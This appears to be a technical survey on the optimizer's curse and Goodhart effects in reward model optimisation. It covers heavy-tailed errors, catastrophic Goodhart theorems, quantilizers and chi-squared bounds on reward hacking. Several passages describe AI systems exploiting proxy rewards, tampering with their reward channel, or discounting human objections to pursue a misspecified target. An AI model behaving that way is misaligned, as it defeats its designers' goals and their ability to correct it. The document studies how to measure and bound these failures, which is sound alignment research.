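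Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied the idea to a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the option's true value by 0.85, and with ten such options by 1.54.

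The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. It is 0.54 if the three true values are spaced 1 apart and 0.07 if they are spaced 3 apart. (The original article printed 0.22 and 0.00, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation.) It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, because an error common to every option shifts all the scores together and doesn't change which one is highest. For a reward model, misjudging the difficulty of a question therefore does no harm in best-of-N if it shifts the scores of all answers to that question equally.

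Smith and Winkler cite the oil engineers' paper, so the link between the two curses is documented. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls publishing a paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007 on much the same bias in decision trees. They had worked independently of Smith and Winkler, but both papers proposed hierarchical Bayesian methods as a remedy. Gelman says his paper has had three citations in almost twenty years and partly blames its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

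### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision maker specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the estimates given those values. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given all the estimates, and pick the option with the highest. The LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes this remedy at length.

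In the normal case, the corrected estimate is Kelley's. Multiplying every score by 0.8 lowers the winner's average score from 3.16 to 2.53, which matches its average true value. But when all the errors have the same spread, the correction doesn't change which answer wins, so the regret remains 0.30.

If some scores are much noisier than others, correcting for the noise can also change which option is chosen. A commenter on the post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box was accurately labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine held 45 each, but their labels were so noisy that one read 60. Someone who goes by the labels takes that box and gets 5 fewer coins than the first box holds. A suitable correction would shrink the noisy labels enough to favour the first box.

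If the prior and the error distribution are right, the corrected estimate is the average true value given everything the decision maker has seen, so choosing on the basis of that information cannot bias it. In that case, another commenter is wrong to object that the corrected numbers are only new estimates with the same problem.

The objection is stronger when those distributions are wrong, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get them. If the designer in the example believes that the error has a standard deviation of 0.25 when it is really 0.5, the correction factor becomes 0.94, and the winner's corrected score is still about 0.45 too high.

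Companies that run many similar experiments can estimate the prior from past results. Mudd and colleagues (2026) use such a method at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and report less bias than existing methods, even when their modelling assumptions are substantially wrong. A designer with a reward model could similarly ask people to grade a batch of ordinary answers, then fit a line that predicts the grade from the score. The line's slope estimates the factor, but only over the range of scores those answers cover.

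### Goodhart's curse

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explicitly connected the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's law in his article *Goodhart's Curse*, which is his name for the combination. If Ĵ is a proxy for the true values J (U and V in the article), optimising Ĵ tends to select points where Ĵ is higher than J, even if the optimiser has no preference for errors.

The article extends the optimizer's curse to mistakes in defining a goal. An AI system can correct errors in its estimate of a formal target by gathering information, but this doesn't correct the difference between the target and what its designers wanted. In Yudkowsky's example, designers define the target by reference to human brains. A less advanced system is unsure what the definition implies, so it treats people's objections as evidence. A more advanced system scans a brain, concludes with confidence that giving people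 heroin best meets the target, and no longer treats their objections as evidence.

Yudkowsky accepts that a Bayesian correction would work with a perfect prior, but he expects a search over a very wide space of options to find whatever flaws the prior has. This is plausible but not a theorem. The article says that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. It also gives a counterexample to the claim that strong optimisation always fails, the case of normal distributions, where the highest score is still the best guide to the highest true value.

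Another of his examples shows how much depends on the error being independent of the true value. Five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. Picking the action with the highest estimate leads to a bad action about 90% of the time and yields about −$17 on average, which is worse than the −$5 average from choosing at random. The bad actions usually have the highest estimate because their estimates are much noisier.

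Scott Garrabrant then used the idea in classifying Goodhart effects. His post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* credits the term to Yudkowsky and lists regression to the mean as the first level. The later paper by Manheim and Garrabrant calls this regressional Goodhart.

### A shortfall but no downturn

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the formula to interpret experiments on language models. They used one large "gold" reward model in place of the true objective, because human judgements are expensive, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

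Their identity for regressional Goodhart is the formula derived above plus an extra term ε. They write J for the gold score and e for the proxy's noise, and assume that J and e are independent and continuous and that J is normal. If e is also normal, ε is zero, and the proof uses standard properties of the normal distribution. Otherwise e must stay within some distance δ of its mean, and ε becomes negligible compared with Var(e) as δ shrinks.

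This second case goes beyond Kelley's formula because small errors can have any shape. An intermediate step in its proof closely resembles a result for normal errors of any size, which Herbert Robbins published in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie. The second case is less useful under strong selection. At a high enough score, the main formula predicts a shortfall greater than δ. That is impossible when no error exceeds δ, so ε can no longer be small there.

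Gao and colleagues interpret the identity to mean that optimisation is split between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances, a four-to-one ratio in the example of the 256 answers. Under these assumptions, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so regressional Goodhart makes the expected gold score lower than the proxy predicts but never makes it fall.

For normal errors this conclusion doesn't even require the true values to be normal. If the error is normal and independent of J, a short calculation shows that the expected true value changes with the score at the rate

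Var(J | Ĵ = s)/Var(e)

which is never negative. Drawing more answers can only push the winning score up, so in the running example it can never lower the winner's average true value, whatever the distribution of J. In the normal case the conditional variance is 0.2, and dividing by 0.25 gives back the factor of 0.8.

The formula describes only averages, so the gold score can still fall on a single question as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from one run with a small reward model. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

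In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold score averaged over many questions rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They thought extremal Goodhart was the more likely cause, because optimisation moves answers away from those the reward model was trained on. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

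Their data on the gold score's decline do not settle which explanation is right, because noise alone can produce a downturn if its distribution is different enough. When J is normal and the independent error has some other shape, the rate of change becomes

1 − Var(e | Ĵ = s)/Var(J)

As the score rises, the expected true value falls wherever the variance of the error given the score exceeds the overall variance of the true value. This never happens with normal errors, but it can with heavy-tailed ones, so the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns that a normal model can be very misleading.

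## When harder selection stops helping

Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy score can undo all the benefit of selection, even when they are unrelated to the true value. If someone keeps only the answers whose proxy score reaches a threshold t, then as t rises, their average true value may grow without limit, level off, or fall back to the average without selection.

If true values follow a normal distribution and the error is independent of them, one formula covers all these outcomes:

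E[J | Ĵ ≥ t] = E[J] + Var(J) · p(t)/P(Ĵ ≥ t)

Here p is the probability density of the score. The formula follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution. The fraction p(t)/P(Ĵ ≥ t), called the *hazard rate* of the score, is high when most surviving answers have only just passed the threshold and low when many have passed it by a wide margin. Normally distributed true values rarely exceed a high threshold by much, so a wide margin usually means a large error.

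In the 256-answer example, the hazard rate grows roughly as 0.8t, and the average true value grows with it. If the error is instead exponential with the same standard deviation of 0.5, both level off at 2. With the usual heavy-tailed errors, the hazard rate eventually falls to zero and the average true value returns to its starting level.

### One extreme error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove limits of this kind without assuming that true values are normal. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which E[J | Ĵ ≥ t] returns to E[J] as t grows:

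- J and e are independent, and J has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means that P(e₁ + e₂ > x)/P(e > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors e₁ and e₂.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(J > t)/P(e > t) tends to zero, so large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors.

The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. For large x, the chance that at least one of two errors exceeds x is also about 2 · P(e > x). So when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost certainly that large by itself. By contrast, two standard normal variables that add up to 10 are most likely to be 5 each, which is e²⁵ times likelier than 10 and 0.

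In the proof, selection multiplies the probability of each true value j by P(e ≥ t − j), the chance that the error e is large enough to bring the score up to the threshold t. When the error is heavy-tailed and t is large, that chance hardly depends on j. With a Cauchy error, a standard heavy-tailed case, and a threshold of 1,000, an answer worth 3 is only about 0.3% more likely to pass than an answer worth 0. Ordinary true values therefore keep almost the same relative frequencies as before selection.

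An answer could also pass because its true value and its error are both fairly large, but subexponential errors make this negligible. Or it could pass because its true value alone is close to t, which the third condition makes rare enough. That condition needs the extra factor of tᵖ because even a rare answer with a true value near t can raise the average noticeably.

If the true value has the heavier tail, the average error returns to its level before selection, and selection works very well. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post behind the paper, also covers the case where the true value and the error have equally heavy tails. A high score then comes almost entirely from one or the other, with equal probability.

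Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of Theorem 5 "catastrophic Goodhart", a name that suggests more damage than the theorem allows. If the error is independent of the true value, better answers are at least as likely to pass the threshold as worse ones, so selection can't lower the average true value below where it started. The same argument covers best-of-N. Still, strong selection has failed if a developer uses it to fix a badly behaved model and the model behaves as badly as before.

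### Errors that are light enough

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It requires the error e to be independent of the true value J, and P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) to tend to zero as t grows, which is true of normal errors. J can have any distribution with a finite mean and no upper limit. Under these conditions, E[J | Ĵ ≥ t] grows without limit as t grows.

The proof compares answers worth less than any chosen level c with answers worth more than c + 1. To pass, an answer in the first group needs an error at least one unit larger than one in the second. As t rises, an error one unit larger becomes vastly less likely, so the first group's share of the answers that pass shrinks to zero. Since c can be any number, the average true value grows without limit. Exponential errors don't satisfy the condition because each extra unit of error always reduces the probability by the same factor, which is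 why the average true value levels off at 2 in the earlier example.

A result about the limit does not guarantee that the average true value rises steadily with the threshold. Suppose true values are standard normal and the proxy is almost exactly right, except that 1% of answers get 10 extra points by mistake. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the answers that pass first increases to about 1.7. It then falls to nearly zero at a threshold of 5, where almost every passing answer is an ordinary one with the mistaken bonus. At higher thresholds it rises again, reaching about 0.8 at a threshold of 10, and keeps rising. Theorem 6 applies if the remaining error is normal and tiny, but the average regains its earlier peak only at scores that about one answer in a thousand reaches.

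Older theory shows that no such dip can occur if the error's density f has a concave logarithm, as it does for normal and exponential errors. For two possible true values j₁ > j₂, a score of s multiplies the odds of j₁ against j₂ by f(s − j₁)/f(s − j₂). When log f is concave, this factor never falls as s rises, so a higher score never makes higher true values less likely, whatever the distribution of J.

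This is an instance of a theorem from the economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom calls one signal more favourable than another if it shifts beliefs upwards for every prior distribution. He proved that higher signals are always more favourable exactly when the odds factor always rises. So if the error's log density is not concave, a higher score is worse news under some distribution of true values.

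The statistician Bradley Efron proved a related result in 1965. If J and e are independent and both have log-concave densities, then the expected value of any increasing function of the two rises with their sum. The expected true value and the expected error therefore both rise with the score. Efron's result requires more of J than the odds argument does, but it covers both parts of the score.

Either theorem implies Gao and colleagues' conclusion that normal noise produces a shortfall but no downturn. Neither implies Theorem 6, because an average can keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit, as it does with exponential errors. Theorem 6 also covers errors like the mistaken bonus, whose log density is not concave.

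Meeden and Isaacson (1977), in *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation*, come closer to Theorem 6. They show that after one very large observation from an exponential family, the posterior distribution of the natural parameter is approximately normal around the parameter's most likely value. This overlaps with Theorem 6 when the error is normal. Theorem 6 also covers other additive errors, but gives less detail about the distribution of the survivors' true values.

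### A normal goal with Cauchy errors

The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density proportional to 1/(γ² + x²), and half of its values lie within γ of the centre. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Suppose the true value is standard normal, the error is an independent Cauchy variable with γ = 0.5, and an answer scores exactly u.

Before anyone sees the score, a true value of j has density φ(j). The score multiplies this by the error's density at u − j. Relative to its value at j = 0, that density is

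(γ² + u²)/(γ² + (u − j)²) ≈ 1 + 2j/u

for large u. The average of J is zero and the average of J² is 1, so the expected true value is about

E[J · (1 + 2J/u)] = 2/u

The result no longer depends on the spread γ, so a more precise proxy gives the same expected value at very high scores. Answers that score at least t have an average value of about 1/t.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error (SD 0.5) | Exponential error (SD 0.5) | Cauchy error (γ = 0.5) |
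|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.94 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

With Cauchy errors, an answer's expected true value peaks at 1.1, when its score is about 2.4. About one answer in twelve scores higher than that, so a typical winner is past the peak once roughly eight answers are drawn. The winner of best-of-256 usually scores above 40, and its true value averages about 0.05, compared with 2.53 under normal errors.

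Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with less extreme distributions. They scaled the true value to a standard deviation of 2 and the error, where possible, to a standard deviation of 1, and varied N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising. With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t distribution, it rose and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began at an N between about 100 and 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has even heavier tails than the Cauchy, selection never helped noticeably.

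### Statisticians who ignore outliers

Bayesian statisticians studied the same limit decades earlier. They asked how someone should update their estimate of an unknown quantity after a single measurement very far from what they expected. If the measurement error is normally distributed, the estimate keeps rising with the measurement, however extreme it gets, but if the error is heavy-tailed, the person should conclude that the measurement went wrong and return to what they believed before.

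Bruno de Finetti discussed the idea in 1961, and Philip Dawid gave general conditions for it in 1973. The quantity being estimated corresponds to J, the measurement to the proxy score, and the prior beliefs to the distribution of true values before selection. If f(s − j)/f(s) tends to 1 for every j as s grows, and stays below a bound that doesn't grow too fast with j, then the score stops carrying information about J and E[J | Ĵ = s] tends to E[J]. Averaging over all scores above a threshold gives the conclusion of Theorem 5.

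Dawid's result is therefore a precedent in the strongest sense for Theorem 5 whenever the error has a density that is smooth enough in the tail. Kwa and colleagues add conditions on tail probabilities that don't require the error to have a density. Their conditions on J can also be weaker. With Cauchy errors, the short argument above needs J to have a finite third moment, while Theorem 5 needs little more than a finite variance.

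Anthony O'Hagan proposed conditions in 1979 that are easier to check than Dawid's. Later statisticians studied the reverse case, where the prior has the heavier tail and the measurement overrides it. This corresponds to the case where the true value has the heavier tail and selection works very well.

In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu applied similar reasoning to people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. If some people's results depend much more on luck than others', the very highest results come mostly from the people whose results are the weakest evidence of their ability, and those just below the top may be more able. A Cauchy error fits this description because it is equivalent to a normal error whose spread varies at random from one answer to the next. Their paper is a precedent for the rise and fall in the table, not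 for the limit in Theorem 5.

### Useless or harmful selection

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same threshold model but track the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction α of candidates. In their *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative.

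Their simplest weak case has a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. Once the threshold exceeds 1, every candidate needs some positive error to pass, and an exponential error overshoots whatever it needs by the same average amount. The size of the score then reveals nothing more about the true value. With an average error of 0.1, the survivors' average true value stays at about 0.9 however far the threshold rises. (The paper's own formula for this level overstates the error by a factor of 12, apparently because of a slip over the variance of the uniform distribution.)

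A power-law error, whose density falls as x^(−β), gives the strong form. When such an error has to reach some minimum, it exceeds that minimum by an average amount proportional to it. If β is 3.5, an error that has to be at least 3 exceeds 3 by 2 on average, while one that has to be at least 6 exceeds 6 by 4. A worse candidate needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold, so if it passes, it scores higher on average than a better candidate that passes. Score and true value are then negatively correlated among the selected candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this correlation can get as low as about −1/2, even when the error is tiny across the whole population.

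As the threshold increases further, the correlation rises back to zero and the average true value falls to its starting level, consistent with Theorem 5. "Harmful" here means that further selection reverses some of the gain from earlier selection.

They also ran numerical calculations with a lognormal error. The true value rose, fell and rose again to a new high, and they could not prove or explain the second rise. Theorem 5 applies here, so the average must return to 0.5, and the second rise, if it is real, must eventually reverse.

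Their most practical result for a designer is a rule of thumb that, when the error is heavy-tailed, trouble can start once α is about as small as ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. By this rule, a proxy whose correlation with the true value is 0.9 would justify selecting no more strictly than about the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

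The rule can be far too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws and ε is 1/256, the downturn comes only when α falls to about one in four million.

### When the error depends on the true value

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, and without that assumption light tails are no longer enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard normal true values. Answers worth between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. The proxy is unbiased at every true value and exact for the best answers. But an answer worth 6 is much rarer than a mediocre one that the proxy overrates by 5 or more, so most answers with high scores are mediocre.

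The average true value tends to 1, not 0 as the paper states, because answers near the top of the mediocre range still have the best chance of passing. The example does show that the average can stop growing, but selection still helps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but whose tail gets heavier as the true value gets lower. As selection gets stronger, it picks the worst candidates, and the average true value falls without limit.

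El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has already shown them. The designers' measure underestimates this effect, but its correlation with the goal is 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best one scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as compelling evidence about real systems. They drew the candidates' settings from a heavy-tailed distribution, so the feedback loop may not be the only reason the errors in the simulation look heavy-tailed.

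Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption for two particular kinds of dependence. The sign of the error changes within their paper. They first write the goal as the proxy plus the discrepancy, and later write the proxy as the goal plus the discrepancy. Their formulas fit only the second version, which matches e = Ĵ − J.

For their Gaussian case, where the average goal grows without limit, they assume that J varies more than e. The result only needs a positive correlation between goal and proxy, or equivalently Var(J) + c > 0, where c is the covariance of J and e. Without that, the average goal can fall without limit even though every tail is light, as it does when Var(J) is 1, Var(e) is 4 and c is −1.5. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal before any selection, so under joint normality a proxy that starts out useful never becomes harmful.

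Their heavy-tailed case starts with an exponential goal whose mean is 1. Low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, arranged so that the errors overall follow a Pareto distribution with P(e > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). Among candidates whose error exceeds x, the goal turns out to be exponential again, with a mean of (η/x)^(b−1). At high thresholds the error accounts for nearly all of the score, so

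E[J | Ĵ > t] ≈ (η/t)^(b−1)

and the goal sinks to zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for this outcome, which makes their definition stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. Under it, the return to the starting level in Theorem 5 counts only as weak.

They stress that a larger b, which means a lighter tail, makes the goal fall faster. This is true for a given threshold, but the share of candidates that pass is also about (η/t)^(b−1), so keeping the top 1% leaves an average goal of about 0.01 whatever b is. The surprising effect therefore depends on measuring optimisation pressure by the threshold rather than by the share kept.

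### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails, using two open models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight, was about 0.20 for the higher values but fluctuated for lower ones. An estimate of 0.20, if reliable, would mean a power law with an exponent of about 5. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's texts, because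 optimisation would start from a model like Llama rather than from random tokens.

They also searched directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would produce it by chance about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. They found no sign of a heavy tail, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

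These measurements are more reassuring about the scores than about the errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled by an equally heavy-tailed true value, which they consider unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where this cancellation might happen. If a few candidates are disastrous but get ordinary scores, such as advice that reads well but causes great harm, the true value has a heavy lower tail and the error has a matching heavy upper tail, and neither appears in the scores.

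Given these results, heavy tails also don't explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues reported. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence, meaning that the features a reward model overrates often make answers worse. They acknowledge that better searches might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring proxies' tails in real applications as future work.

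### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Maier and colleagues base their claim that "the Goodhart breakpoint cannot be located ex ante" on El-Mhamdi's two papers and on the lack of a formal definition of the true goal. They also say that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. This is too strong if the error is independent of the goal. By Theorem 6, a normal error does no lasting damage if the goal has no upper limit, even when the goal has a much thinner tail than the error.

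The first claim doesn't follow from the theorems either. If J is normal with a known variance and the error is independent, the hazard rate formula gives the average true value at every threshold from the distribution of scores alone. Anyone can collect any number of scores without knowing how to define J. In the Cauchy example, they could use the formula to find that it is best to keep roughly the top fifth of answers, whose average true value is about 0.8.

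The main obstacle is dependence between the error and the true value. In the example of the 256 answers, true value rises by an average of 0.8 points for each extra point of score. Now suppose the error has a variance of 2.05 and a covariance of −0.9 with the true value. The scores and the true values each have the same distribution as before, but true value now rises by only 0.08 points per point of score. With a variance of 2.45 and a covariance of −1.1, it falls by 0.08 points, so selecting for higher scores does harm. These cases can't be told apart from the scores alone, however many are collected.

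Graded answers can distinguish them. For best-of-N, a developer can also grade the winning answers at increasing values of N and stop when their average quality starts to fall. The developer has to pass the breaking point to find it, but this does little harm if nobody uses the answers before they are graded. The method is much worse when a system acts in the world before anyone can judge the results, or when the failures are too subtle for graders to notice. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems like that. The claim is plausible for those systems, but it rests on the difficulty of judging them rather than on the theorems about tails.

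## Bounds from the spread of the error and the distance moved

By grading ordinary answers, a designer learns how the error behaves under the base policy. To limit the error after optimisation, the designer also needs to know how far behaviour has moved. The *density ratio* measures this for each outcome x:

w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x)

It is how many times likelier x is after optimisation than before, and it averages 1 under the base policy. Any average after optimisation is a weighted average from before it:

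E_π[e] = E_π₀[w · e]

The average error can therefore grow only if optimisation favours outcomes with large errors, and a limit on w limits that growth. The argument doesn't need the most problematic assumption behind the results on noisy scores and tails, which is that the error is independent of the true value.

### Capping the density ratio

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Actions in that fraction become 1/q times likelier and the rest become impossible, so w never exceeds 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative,

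E_π[c] = E_π₀[w · c] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[c]

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base policy, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a single one-in-10,000 answer by 20 points. A maximiser always picks that answer, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it 1% of the time, so the cap reduces the average error from 20 points to 0.2.

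Taylor also showed that no agent with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times likelier, a cost function that was nonzero only for that action would break the guarantee. Every such agent must therefore keep w at or below 1/q, and the expected proxy score is highest when w is 1/q for the top-ranked actions and zero elsewhere. Best-of-N makes any given answer at most N times likelier, because N draws are at most N times likelier than one draw to include it. In the running example, a quantilizer with q = 1/256 would average 3.32, compared with 3.16 for best-of-256, under the same cap.

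The guarantee is only as good as the base policy. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* explains why the guarantee might be good enough when the base policy imitates a human teacher. A teacher may leave some possible failures out of the reward function, but shouldn't forget mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes two situations in which quantilizers do badly. The first is when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences. The base policy's expected cost may then be large but balanced by equally large benefits, and the quantilizer can multiply the cost without keeping the benefits. The second is when an agent makes repeated decisions, because the caps multiply. An agent that makes 20 choices and at most doubles the probability of each option can make one particular sequence about a million times more likely.

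For moderate q, anyone who can sample from the base policy can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a large batch and picking at random from the top fraction q. LessWrong's *Quantilization* nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A matching result from finance also covers errors of either sign. *Conditional value at risk* at level q is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. By a standard theorem, this equals the largest average loss under any reweighting with w ≤ 1/q, because the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the largest losses. Applied to errors instead of losses, the theorem implies that the average error after optimisation can't exceed the average of the largest fraction q of errors under the base policy. Taylor's cost bound follows, since the worst fraction q of a non-negative cost averages at most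 1/q times the overall average.

In the running example, the largest 1/256 of the errors average about 1.48, so the gap after best-of-256 is at most 1.48. Since the score rises by 3.16, the true value must rise by at least 1.68. It actually rises by 2.53. The lower bound of 1.68 is by far the best guarantee for the example that doesn't assume independence, but it requires knowing the average of the largest 1/256 of the errors, and a graded batch of a few hundred answers would contain only one or two of those.

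*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose observed reward may be wrong because of a bug, a deceived supervisor or their own tampering. Ordinary noise is easier to handle, because a noisy reward can still be right on average. One remedy is to give the agent information about a state from outside that state, so that it doesn't rely only on a reward observed in a state that may be corrupt. The other is to have the agent choose at random among states that look good.

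The density ratio gives a regret bound for this second remedy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most a share ε of states give corrupt rewards. The agent settles in a random state among those with an observed reward of at least 1 − δ, and these make up at least a share δ of all states. Its state is then corrupt with probability at most ε/δ, so its expected true reward is at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε/δ). Choosing δ = √ε gives

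regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √ε)²

With 1% of states corrupt, the regret is at most 0.19, whereas a maximiser might settle in a corrupt state that is worth nothing and have a regret of 1.

### The chi-squared bound

A designer is more likely to know the error's standard deviation under the base policy, σₑ, than the shape of its tail. That is enough for a bound if the designer also knows how much the density ratio varies. Write ē for the average error under the base policy. Then:

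gap = E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] = E_π₀[(w − 1) · e] = E_π₀[(w − 1)(e − ē)]

Subtracting ē changes nothing because w − 1 averages zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

gap ≤ σₑ · √χ²

where χ² = E_π₀[(w − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence*, the variance of the density ratio under the base policy.

The two sides are equal when e − ē is proportional to w − 1, meaning the proxy overrates each outcome in proportion to how much optimisation favours it. So no smaller bound can hold for every error with this standard deviation.

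For best-of-N with continuous scores, consider an answer that outscores a fraction u of all answers. It wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so w = N · uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging w² over u gives N²/(2N − 1), and therefore

χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1 = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

For 256 answers this is about 127, with a square root of about 11.3. With σₑ = 0.5, the gap is at most 5.64, nine times the actual gap of 0.63. The winner's score rises by only 3.16, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in true value and allows a loss of up to 2.48. In the worst case, the proxy is almost exactly right about most answers but overrates the very highest-scoring ones by about 11 points.

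Under weaker selection, the bound does guarantee that the true value rises. The guaranteed rise is largest at nine draws, where it is 0.69 and the actual rise is 1.33. The guarantee disappears a little after 50 draws, because the bound on the gap grows roughly as √N while the highest of N normal scores grows far more slowly.

Statisticians published the same inequality around 1950. John Hammersley in 1950, and Douglas Chapman and Herbert Robbins in 1951, wanted to know how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from data. They showed that any statistic T satisfies

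Var_π₀(T) ≥ (E_π[T] − E_π₀[T])²/χ²

If the average of T changes when the distribution changes from π₀ to π, T must have at least a certain variance under π₀. Replacing T with the error and solving for the difference in averages gives the bound on the gap. The bound is therefore a rearrangement of the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality. Hammersley, Chapman and Robbins used the inequality to bound a variance from below, while the newer papers use it to bound a shift from above.

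The economist Paul Samuelson covered an extreme case in "How Deviant Can You Be?" (1968), which showed that no number in a group of N can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean. If the base policy gives N outcomes equal probability and optimisation picks one of them, w is N for that outcome and 0 for the others, so χ² is N − 1 and the two results coincide. For a fixed pool of 256 answers, the limit is about 16 standard deviations, or 8 points in the example. This is higher than 5.64 points because a single answer that is certain to be in the pool can now account for the whole spread of the error.

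### Correlated proxies

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use this kind of bound in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. They therefore define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The definition doesn't limit the proxy's error on states and actions the base policy never visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

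Their main theorem takes one step more than the bound on the gap. Let Z and Ẑ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and treat Ẑ − rZ as the error. Its variance is

1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r²

By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average under π is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations:

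E_π[Z] ≥ (E_π[Ẑ] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Here χ² compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. In the running example the formula again gives −2.48, because Ẑ − rZ is the original error rescaled when the error is independent of the true value.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certain to beat the base policy. But for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive guarantee. Much of the proxy's variation in these environments comes from differences between starting states, which no policy can change. A reward model whose scores mainly reflect how easy a question is would have the same problem, since the language model doesn't choose its questions.

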